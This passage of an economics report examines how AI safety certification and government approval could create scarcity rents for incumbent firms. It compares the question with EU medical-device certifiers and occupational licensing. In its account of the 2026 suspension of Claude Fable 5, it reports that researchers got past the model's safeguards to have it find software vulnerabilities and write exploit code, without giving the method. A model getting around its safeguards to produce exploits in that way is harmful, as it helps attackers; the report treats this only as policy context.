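Whether incumbents want a long queue depends mainly on whether they have to wait in it themselves. If certificates are permanent, a certified company never has to return to the certifier. In the earlier Cournot example, each month that the fourth company waits is then worth about 15 to each of the three incumbents (182.25 divided by 12), and the shortage costs them nothing.

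If every new model instead needs its own certificate and an incumbent releases four a year, adding a month to the queue delays the newcomer's entry by a month but also delays all four of the incumbent's models by a month. The incumbent loses overall if a month's delay to one model costs it more than about 3.8, only 9 percent of its monthly profit of 42. With a threshold this low, most companies that release models often should want more certification capacity.

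Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models lose most of their share to newer ones from rivals, so a queue that delays every company's new models also helps existing models keep their share for longer. The company with the best model on the market may welcome the delay, while a company with a better one waiting for review will want it to end. Because the lead changes hands often, the same company could lobby for more reviewers one year and lose interest the next.

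Priority review for itself is also more attractive to an incumbent than more review capacity for everyone. It could argue that companies with a good safety record need quick reviews so that fixes reach users without delay. Reviewers might then set aside a newcomer's file whenever an incumbent's arrives.

| Submissions a month | Rule | Incumbents' average stay | Newcomers' average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
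| 8 | One queue | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 9.5 | One queue | 2 months | 2 months |
| 9.5 | Incumbents first | 0.4 months | 8 months |
| 9.5 | One queue, capacity of 11 | 0.67 months | 0.67 months |

With the fast lane, incumbents get through certification faster than they did before the surge in submissions, while newcomers wait eight months. The fast lane also removes incumbents' reason to pay for more reviewers. Per-model certificates therefore align the interests of incumbents and newcomers only if both wait in the same queue.

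A certificate for the whole company would free incumbents from the queue altogether, and there is a serious safety argument for it too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine all of a company's practices together, because risk arises from the way its models, hardware and governance interact. However, they warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodically examining slow-moving matters such as safety culture, using continuous automated monitoring, and conducting new reviews after major changes such as a new release. The Council on Foreign Relations article also argues that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that keep changing.

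Repeated review can be justified on competitive as well as safety grounds, because a company that must return with each release has a stake in how quickly the certifier works. But each review uses some of the certifier's capacity. Requiring a full review after every minor update could therefore create a shortage, even though it would also give incumbents a reason to oppose one.

### Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers

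The EU's medical-device rules are a well-documented case of too few certifiers. The EU adopted the stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017 after several scandals, including one over breast implants that a manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone that its notified body (certifier) had not approved. The regulation, which has applied since May 2021, demands stronger clinical evidence and required notified bodies to obtain a new designation before issuing certificates under it.

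Many took years to do so. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported only 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. By February 2026 there were 52, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Meanwhile, applications piled up. The running totals below come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, whose members issue about four fifths of the certificates.

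| End of year | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

These bodies issued 24 certificates per 100 new applications in 2021 and 85 per 100 in 2025. The gap between applications and certificates overstates the queue, because some applicants withdraw or fail, and one application can lead to several certificates.

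Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 to replace them. Team-NB (2023) wrote that it was evident by the end of 2021 that notified bodies could not recertify every device in time. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, subject to conditions. The extension kept needed products in hospitals, but it was also a temporary form of grandfathering, because manufacturers with old certificates could keep selling while newcomers had to pass the new assessment first.

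Many holders of old certificates used the extra time they were given. In the December 2025 round of its survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of 52 notified bodies had clients who asked to postpone submitting their technical documents. Of those 48 bodies, 44 reported that at least a quarter of files were delayed. Twenty-two of the 52 also reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all their intended devices to the new rules. Some of these clients were probably unprepared, not just slow, but the extension removed the pressure to finish in either case.

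The shortage of certifiers has since eased. By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies were taking new clients, and in the February 2026 survey, only about 6 percent of the reasons for refusing an application were a lack of resources at the notified body. Yet most bodies took more than a year to issue a certificate. For a certificate covering both quality management and a product, 51 percent of bodies reported taking 13 to 18 months from the date the contract was signed, and another 31 percent reported 19 to 24 months.

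Certifiers cause only part of this delay. The European Commission attributes the time about equally to manufacturers and notified bodies. In the latest survey, only 14 of the 52 bodies considered more than half of the submissions they received complete. Hiring more reviewers alone would therefore have left much of the wait in place.

The effects on small companies are harder to measure. About 90 percent of the notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized, so many of the incumbents that the extension protected were also small. The Commission concluded that the rules burden such companies disproportionately, mainly because they have less money and staff for clinical evidence and long procedures. But this conclusion rests largely on what companies told it, and its data didn't let it compare costs relative to company size. According to RAPS, a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission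 found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges, but the Commission considers it impossible so far to isolate the effect of the rules on the supply of devices.

These figures show that a shortage of certifiers can last for years without any cap, and that lawmakers gave relief to existing certificate holders first. They don't show that incumbents made more money. The complaints about the shortage also fit the point about renewal. Device makers needed new certificates for their old products, and companies were the largest group among those who complained to the Commission about delays and limited capacity. They would have had much less reason to complain if their old certificates had been permanent.

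The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make certificates closer to permanent by abolishing their five-year limit and replacing recertification with periodic reviews that depend on a device's risk. Older devices for rare conditions could stay on the market under their old approval, subject to conditions. The proposal would also reduce fees for the smallest manufacturers. Notified bodies would be less involved in assessing low- and medium-risk devices, which would free capacity for everyone. The longer certificates would mainly help companies that already have one, although any reviewer time they free would also help others.

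### How scarce AI evaluators are

European notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff assessing medical devices at the end of 2025. No comparable public survey of AI evaluators seems to exist, so the evidence that they are scarce is mainly expert judgment.

The Council on Foreign Relations article says that, after access to the models, the scarcest resource for a future American regulator would be people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way. Two of its three authors held senior AI posts at the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agencies that would supply much of this expertise. The article adds that the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A certifier would so have to recruit from the companies it assesses, or from the same small pool of candidates they hire from.

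Brundage and colleagues also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors, without a loss of quality. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits. However, the paper's proposals also include cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. These would protect auditors' independence but temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people from working as auditors.

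Higher pay would attract more people to auditing, and the money could come from fees on applicants, as it does in American drug approval. Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, which would let new auditors start with simpler work before qualifying for the rest. They also suggest automating audit procedures wherever feasible. That could raise capacity faster than hiring, although people would still have to judge whether the automated tests measure the right thing.

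An AI certifier would have far fewer applicants than Europe's notified bodies, which had about 13,600 clients under the Medical Device Regulation at the end of 2025, so a few dozen additional evaluators might make a large difference. But a shortage would also cause harm sooner, because frontier AI models lose much of their share of revenue within months, and Europe needed about five years to go from 18 notified bodies to more than 50.

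## How government approval and certification earn AI companies revenue

How much an AI company loses while waiting for approval, and how much its rivals gain, depends on what the approval allows. Approval can let a company release a model, sell to government agencies, defend itself better in court or offer a restricted model to selected customers. In each case, some of the extra revenue may pay for real assurance, and some may be a scarcity rent.

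### Permission to release a model

In June 2026, the US government restricted the newest models of two leading AI companies. Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

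The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

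The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model before the model was on sale. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed this account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

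The export controls legally bound Anthropic, whereas OpenAI received a request that it could have refused. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Without a published standard to plan for, even a strict one, a company can only negotiate. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to do so, which a small developer would find harder.

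While Fable was off the market, OpenAI and Google could compete for its customers. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, any sales they gained were scarcity rent. If Fable did pose an additional danger, some of those sales were a return on offering a safer product. The new filter suggests that the review achieved something, but it doesn't show whether every user had to lose access in the meantime. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company also made "many changes" during its review. Without a public standard, customers can't tell how much those changes improved safety.

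### What a 30-day wait costs

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 could cost a developer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $185 million a day, or $5.5 billion in 30 days.

Delaying one model costs much less than this, because the company keeps selling its older ones. The loss depends on what share of the month's revenue the new model would have earned, and how much of that share the company can't recover through older models or later sales. The percentages below are assumptions.

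| Case | New model's share of revenue | Part lost for good | Revenue lost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | $0.1 billion |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | $0.7 billion |
| High | 60% | 60% | $2.0 billion |

The company would lose less profit, because it also saves the cost of running the model for those customers. If the government tests the model while the company is still testing it, the wait may cost the company nothing.

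The decline in a model's market share gives another estimate. Suppose a new version's revenue halves every twelve weeks, roughly as Zhang and colleagues found, in a market of constant size, and rivals release their models on schedule. A version kept off the market for its first 30 days then loses about 22 percent of the revenue it would have earned over its lifetime. It loses less if its rivals also have to wait.

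Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, nearly all of them in the second quarter, when Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Rijo attributes the swing to $5 billion of short-term computing. Anthropic could therefore absorb a suspension of this length, while a start-up with a single product and a few months of cash might not be able to. These results don't show what Anthropic would have earned without the suspension.

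### Selling to government agencies

A US federal agency generally needs a security authorisation before it can put its data into a commercial cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), provides a common assessment that agencies can reuse. A company with FedRAMP authorisation can therefore sell to many agencies without starting again at each one, while a rival without it has trouble selling to any. The assessment covers areas such as encryption, access controls and incident response. It doesn't test whether a model would help somebody plan an attack, so it provides real assurance about data security but very little about the dangers a frontier-model certificate would address.

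Under the traditional process, a company documents its security controls, pays an accredited private assessor to test them and finds an agency to sponsor its application. The need for a sponsor favours incumbents, because an agency has little reason to sponsor a product it doesn't expect to use, and a newcomer can't easily win federal users without authorisation.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of government approval ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because companies and agencies calculated it differently. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $5 million of revenue in about 40 minutes, while the same sum could cover a start-up's payroll for a year.

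Recent changes have made entry easier. In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Its first pilot required no agency sponsor. Later that year, GSA said the typical wait for its review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. In August 2025, it began to prioritise conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal employees. This priority gives AI companies an advantage over other software vendors. Among AI companies, it mostly helps those with a finished product that agencies already want, while removing the sponsor requirement helps newcomers most.

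A model developer can also avoid the wait by selling through a cloud company that already has authorisation. Agencies have been able to use Anthropic's models through Amazon's government cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. The cloud company can charge for this access, so it may collect part of any scarcity rent.

The first large federal offers brought in very little revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. They presumably hoped that agencies would pay full price later. Competition between a few approved sellers was enough to push the opening price almost to zero, but sellers could still earn rents once agencies have built their work around one product and find it costly to switch.

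Authorisation also doesn't protect a supplier from losing a customer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

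### A better position in court

A certificate can also be valuable to a company that faces lawsuits. Connecticut enacted an AI law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five private verifiers (IVOs). According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the verifiers' certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability.

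Suppose a developer expects claims of $100 million a year and would lose half of them, costing it $50 million. If the certificate lowers its chance of losing each claim from 50 to 30 percent, this partial protection would save it $20 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the real effect will depend on how Connecticut's courts treat the certificates.

If the assessment leads the developer to improve its model, fewer people are injured and the developer has earned its saving. If the assessment changes nothing, the $20 million saving comes from injured people who would otherwise have received compensation. This is a transfer rather than a scarcity rent, because the developer would save the same amount even if every rival had a certificate. Scarcity gives the developer a further advantage only when a rival that deserves the same protection can't get it.

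The limit of five applies to IVOs, not to the certificates they issue. If each IVO could assess 20 companies a year, together they could certify 100, which may be more than enough. But if only one of the five can assess frontier models, its capacity will limit certification for all frontier developers. It could also raise its fees without fear of a sixth IVO entering the market, so the scarcity rent would go to the certifier. AI companies would then have a reason to ask for more IVOs, unless the high fees also kept out their own rivals.

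LawAI's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers under such schemes, which rewards certifiers for being lenient. It suggests mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

### Access to restricted models

AI companies sell some models only to selected customers. A company may restrict a model because it is dangerous, but the restriction can also hurt customers who compete with the company's own products. For example, Anthropic sells a coding tool, Claude Code, and also supplies models to rival coding tools.

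*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses this as foreclosure, in which a company keeps competitors from getting something they need. The paper describes the restriction with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public one, divided by the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 100 on a test and the best public one scores 70, τ is 0.3. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

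In Besanson's model, the company's gain from foreclosure rises with either number as long as the other is above zero. He proposes several warning signs, including a product τ × κ above 0.2 without adequate transparency. The product in this example is 0.27.

Anthropic gave an earlier restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 12 partners in April 2026. Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 for its cybersecurity skills and κ at 0.95, so their product is about 0.24 to 0.38. His κ seems too low, because he also reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, and a release to 12 partners would exclude over 99.99 percent of them. The product exceeds 0.2 with either value of κ. Besanson treats his calibration as illustrative, not as an estimate.

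A high product means the company has a commercial incentive to restrict access, but the restriction may still benefit society. Suppose an unrestricted release would cause expected external harm of 500 a year, and excluded customers lose 300 more from the restriction than the company gains. Society gains 100 (400 − 300) if the restriction prevents 80 percent of the harm, but loses 250 (300 − 50) if it prevents only 10 percent.

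Since regulators can't directly observe how much harm a restriction prevents, Besanson proposes three conditions for presuming it legitimate. The company must publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for a wider release. He judges that Anthropic met these conditions in April, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. The second condition is the most convincing, because a company that admits competitors gives up much of the profit from excluding them. However, giving Google access doesn't help a small security company that is still excluded.

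The government had a say in which customers got access to the GPT-5.6 preview, whereas Besanson wrote about companies that choose their own partners. *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026) reports that Altman told employees officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI published its reason for the restriction and promised a broad release within weeks, but the criteria for choosing customers don't appear to be public. The chosen customers may themselves have received a scarcity rent, since they could use a better model before their competitors.

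A rival's progress can end the profit from a restricted model before its owner releases it, unless the government restricts the rival's model too. Besanson's further claim that the profit lasts until release is therefore probably too strong. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, reported that the top version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on a cybersecurity test, using about a third of the output tokens.

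### How approval can hurt the company that holds it

A government that can protect a company's profit can also threaten it. Stigler had described politicians who create rents for an industry. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), Fred McChesney added that politicians can also threaten to impose costs, then accept something valuable, such as donations or political support, for not doing so. He called this rent extraction. Politicians can threaten ordinary returns on past investment as well as scarcity rents, because a company that has already paid to train a model will give up a lot to keep selling it.

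In the earlier Cournot example with three certified companies, each earns 506.25 a year. An official who threatens to admit a fourth company puts 182.25 of that at risk for each of them, while a threat to suspend one company's certificate puts all of that company's profit at risk. If the suspension went ahead, the other two companies would each earn 900. Their combined gain of 787.5 is more than the threatened company would pay to prevent the suspension. Discretion over individual companies can thus turn incumbents against one another, even if they would all oppose a newcomer.

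The same example shows how much risk would cancel the benefit of a closed market. With four companies and no risk of suspension, an incumbent earns 324 a year, which is worth 3,240 at 10 percent interest. With three companies and a yearly chance *h* of losing its certificate for good, its expected value is:

506.25 × (1 − *h*) / (0.10 + *h*)

This equals 3,240 when *h* is about 4.9 percent. An incumbent that thinks the risk is higher should prefer open entry under fixed rules to a protected market where officials can withdraw approval at will.

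After the Fable suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would complete its stock-market listing by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. It expected lost demand to matter less than Anthropic having to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions could cause revenue losses and disruption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

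The evidence for rent extraction is weaker. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some developers made sizable donations to Trump or related projects while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. This shows there was an opportunity for a bargain but doesn't establish that one took place. When the controls on Fable ended, Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its models, along with dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. A company under threat might offer these things to get its product back, but they could also improve government testing. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the commitments at least partly continued earlier policy.

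### Which channels exist in December 2026

FedRAMP is the most established of these channels, and companies already use it to reach federal customers. The government can also delay or stop the release of particular models, through export controls or an informal request, but this gives companies no certificate to apply for and keep. Selective access is another channel, although AI companies can create it without official approval.

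Legal protection is at an earlier stage, because Connecticut's scheme is only a pilot. The federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, has become a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July. If it passed, the supply of licensed IVOs could become a source of scarcity rent nationwide. The strongest legal barrier to selling AI in the United States is currently a data-security authorisation that applies only to sales to the federal government.

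## What occupational licensing shows about restricting entry

Nobody knows yet how AI companies would behave after holding safety certificates for decades, but economists have closely studied the effects of licensing doctors, lawyers and hairdressers, who have needed licences for far longer. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) note in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* that about one in five employed working-age Americans holds an occupational licence.

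People often confuse whether licensing raises licence holders' incomes and the prices their customers pay with whether licence holders try to limit their own numbers. Incomes can rise without any such effort, because few people will spend years in training unless the job then pays more. A profession can also try to limit its numbers and fail.

### Incomes and prices

American states differ in which jobs they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants but neighbouring Wisconsin doesn't, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas used these differences to estimate how licensing affects pay, hours and employment. They used a large government survey to measure the share of workers in each occupation and state who hold a licence. They then checked whether pay, hours and employment were unusual where that share was unusually high, given what was normal for the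 occupation nationally and for the state as a whole. The method assumes that states that license a job don't otherwise differ from the rest in ways that affect that job.

"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" finds that moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing raises average wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduces employment by 29 percent. Customers also pay higher prices, but they are willing to pay more because licensing improves training or attracts better workers. This offsets about 80 percent of the price increase, so a customer who pays $10 more gets extra quality worth about $8.

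Licensed workers' higher pay covers only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Licensing destroys about 12 percent of the occupational surplus, which is the total value that workers and customers gain from trading the occupation's services. Workers bear about 70 percent of that loss and customers about 30 percent.

Kleiner and Soltas point to grandfathering, which exempts existing workers from new requirements, to explain why workers support a rule that makes workers worse off. For every $100 that a newcomer spends on required training, higher pay returns about $60. An exempt incumbent gets the $60 without spending anything. A licence can therefore raise pay by 15 percent without giving later entrants any scarcity rent.

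These estimates cover only occupations that some states license and others don't. They can't be applied directly to surgeons, because every American state requires a licence to practise surgery, which leaves no unlicensed states for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas found that buyers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from this, they estimated that licensing would raise willingness to pay by about 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, enough to make it worthwhile. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that the losses from licensing are concentrated in occupations where the case for it is doubtful.

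A pay premium doesn't prove that a scarcity rent exists. Bamieh, Cintolesi and Pagliero (2026), in *Estimating the Returns to Occupational Licensing*, compared law graduates in Turin who had scored just above and just below the pass mark in their first bar exam. Those who became lawyers after narrowly passing earned about €20,000 a year, or 50 percent, more than they would have earned in other work. However, the gain went almost entirely to the best-paid lawyers, and lawyers' incomes varied twice as much as those of other law graduates. Someone with an ordinary dislike of risk would therefore have found law about as attractive as other work.

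Bamieh and colleagues conclude that the premium is compensation for risk, not a monopoly rent. Candidates can retake the Italian exam as often as they like, and most who fail at first eventually pass. Lawyers' combined revenue also doesn't fall where there are more lawyers, as it would if competition were eroding their margins. The revenue evidence is weaker, since a place with plenty of legal work could both attract lawyers and keep their revenue high.

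A reform in Uruguay comes closer to isolating the rent. It gave licences to accountancy students who already had jobs, without requiring more training. According to Bamieh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Blanchard and others found that the earnings of incumbent accountants fell by about 9 percent. If the new licence holders were as capable as the old ones, that 9 percent was scarcity rent. In the licensing research, this is the closest parallel to certifying a fourth AI company and measuring the effect on the other three.

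*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) draws on surveys from 44 countries and finds that licensed workers earned 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones. The licensed share of the workforce ranged from about 14 percent in Denmark to more than 40 percent in India and South Africa. Countries with more licensing tended to be poorer and worse governed, but this doesn't show that licensing was the cause. As Hartley and Kleiner acknowledge, a country with weak institutions may adopt more licensing in the hope of improving quality.

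Janna Johnson reviewed the American research in *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Winter 2026). She writes that licensing "erects barriers that can restrict labor supply and worker mobility" (quoted in Miron 2026, *Freeing Workers to Work*). Licensing usually raises pay and prices, but the amount of that increase that is rent ranges from perhaps none among Turin's lawyers to 9 percent of earnings among Uruguay's accountants.

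### What licence holders do about their numbers

Licence holders in the United States are well placed to restrict entry to their occupations because they run most of the boards that control it. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth 2017) examined the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, must have a majority of members who practise the occupation the board regulates. About 78 percent of boards can make rules themselves. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski 2022) found that dozens of states require the governor to pick the industry's board members from a list drawn up by its professional association. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which published Slivinski's study, campaigns against such rules, but readers can check the claim against the statutes.

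Dentists are useful on a dental board because they know what bad dentistry looks like, but they may also profit from keeping competitors out, as North Carolina's board showed. Dentists there began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service at lower prices, some from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, most of the complaints were about the low prices and few warned of harm to customers. Eight of the board's ten members during the period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

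Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the state's law didn't specify that whitening was dentistry. The board also wrote to mall operators, suggesting that they consider expelling the kiosks. It never made a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have had to review. The letters drove the cheaper whiteners out of the market.

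The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, won a case against North Carolina's dental board. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a board controlled by active competitors is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor itself. The Court reasoned that professional ethics and self-interest can blend in ways that even the people involved find hard to tell apart, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

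The dentists in this case were trying to exclude unlicensed sellers, not new dentists. This is similar to what we would expect from the earlier Cournot example, where certified companies gained more from a ban on uncertified models than from keeping out the next applicant.

A profession can restrict entry less visibly by making its exam harder. Most American law graduates must pass a state bar exam before they can practise. Many states scale the scores so that a given pass mark represents the same level of performance in each of them, which lets researchers compare their standards. If 79 percent of a group of candidates passed under Alabama's standard, 39 percent of the same group would pass under California's.

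In *The Impact of Potential Labor Supply on Licensing Exam Difficulty*, Pagliero (2013) tested whether states raise the pass mark on the bar exam when more people apply. A plain comparison could understate the effect, because some candidates avoid a state whose exam has become harder. He therefore also estimated the effect using the number of students who had entered the state's law schools three years earlier, when they were unlikely to know about later changes to the exam. In this estimate, doubling the number of candidates was associated with a pass mark about 11 points (8 percent) higher. The table applies his pass rates to a state that starts with 100 candidates.

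| Candidates | Pass mark | Pass rate | Number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original | 73% | 73 |
| 200 | Original | 73% | 146 |
| 200 | 3.5 points higher (plain comparison) | 61% | 122 |
| 200 | 11 points higher (law-school method) | 36% | 72 |

Pagliero writes that, under the larger estimate, the harder exam cancels about half of the increase in successful candidates. That is right for the 100 additional candidates, of whom 36 pass instead of 73. But the original 100 also take the harder exam, so on these figures the total number of new lawyers hardly changes. The exam therefore works almost like a fixed annual quota, although no law sets one.

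The estimate rests on few decisions, because only 14 of the 37 states in the data changed their pass mark during the period. A harder exam also doesn't prove a selfish motive. A board that cared only about clients might become choosier when it had plenty of candidates, since it could do so without leaving anyone short of a lawyer. In *What is the objective of professional licensing?*, Pagliero (2011) tested these two explanations against each other, and the results supported capture. Pagliero (2010) had found in *Licensing Exam Difficulty and Entry Salaries in the US Market for Lawyers* that a 1 percent harder exam was associated with 1.7 percent higher median starting salaries, so lawyers had something to gain from a harder exam whatever the examiners' motives.

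The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, has a more mixed record. In 1968 it supported expanding medical schools until they could admit every qualified applicant. But by 1997 the AMA and five other medical groups had issued a joint statement calling the number of physicians entering the workforce each year "clearly excessive". The economist Dean Baker, who quotes the statement, argues that the AMA wanted to keep doctors' salaries high.

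Congress agreed with the forecast, and in 1997 it capped the number of hospital training positions that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would pay for. Doctors need this training after medical school to practise independently. According to *US residency training before and after the 1997 Balanced Budget Act*, the number of doctors in training stayed at about 98,000 until 2002 and then rose to 106,000 by 2007. It could rise because the cap limited only federal money, and hospitals could still pay for extra positions from other sources.

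Doctors expected a surplus, and an official advisory committee had predicted one of 145,000 physicians by 2000. In *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996), the Institute of Medicine thought the country was on course to exceed that. The surplus never came close to what the experts had predicted, according to California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS*. A federal advisory council reversed its position in November 2003. The AMA did the same within weeks, according to its own newspaper, American Medical News (2004), and later called for more training positions.

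It is hard to conclude from this evidence that the AMA restricted entry for money, because disinterested experts made the same mistake. But doctors had little reason to question a forecast of too many doctors. The cap also outlasted the forecast. Hospitals, which employ doctors and receive the training money, are still asking Congress for 15,000 more funded positions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Medical Education*.

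Medical schools have also grown slowly. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. Between 1980 and 2025, the American population grew by 50 percent and the number of people over 64 by 140 percent, but first-year places at MD-granting schools grew by only 34 percent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The blog's author considers this consistent with a profession that limits supply to protect its pay, though medical schools are also expensive to build and run.

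*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) compiles the dates of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state began regulating the job rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association forming there. States were also more likely to begin regulating a job after immigration brought in more competitors.

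But Carollo and colleagues also found that states licensed jobs more often, and earlier, when mistakes would have serious consequences for customers. A licensing law can have both sincere and self-interested supporters, a mixture economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the limits made smuggling more profitable.

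More than half of the milder occupational rules, such as voluntary certification, eventually gave way to licensing, and states rarely repealed licensing requirements. Most American AI safety schemes are still voluntary, and this history is a reason to watch whether they become mandatory once AI companies and auditors have organised around them.

### Whether stricter entry improves quality

The best evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from midwifery. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020) studied early midwifery laws and found that fewer mothers died where midwives needed a licence. Their paper is one of 29 entries in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of research on licensing and quality.

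| Relationship of licensing to quality | Entries |
|---|---|
| Positive | 5 |
| Mixed | 9 |
| No effect | 12 |
| Negative | 3 |

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights licensing rules in court, published some of the research in the table, including a study of Louisiana's licence for florists. Even so, the range of results is informative because it shows that an occupation's danger alone doesn't predict whether licensing will work well. Of two studies of physicians, one found no effect on quality and the other had mixed results, and easing the rules for nurse practitioners made no difference to mortality.

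Many of these studies examine the effect of a stricter or looser requirement, not the difference between having a licence and having none. For example, the 150-hour rule, which states introduced at different times, increased the university study that a certified public accountant needs. Barrios found in *Occupational licensing and accountant quality* that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession without visibly improving entrants' later careers. An earlier version of the paper also found that accountants who qualified under the rule earned more.

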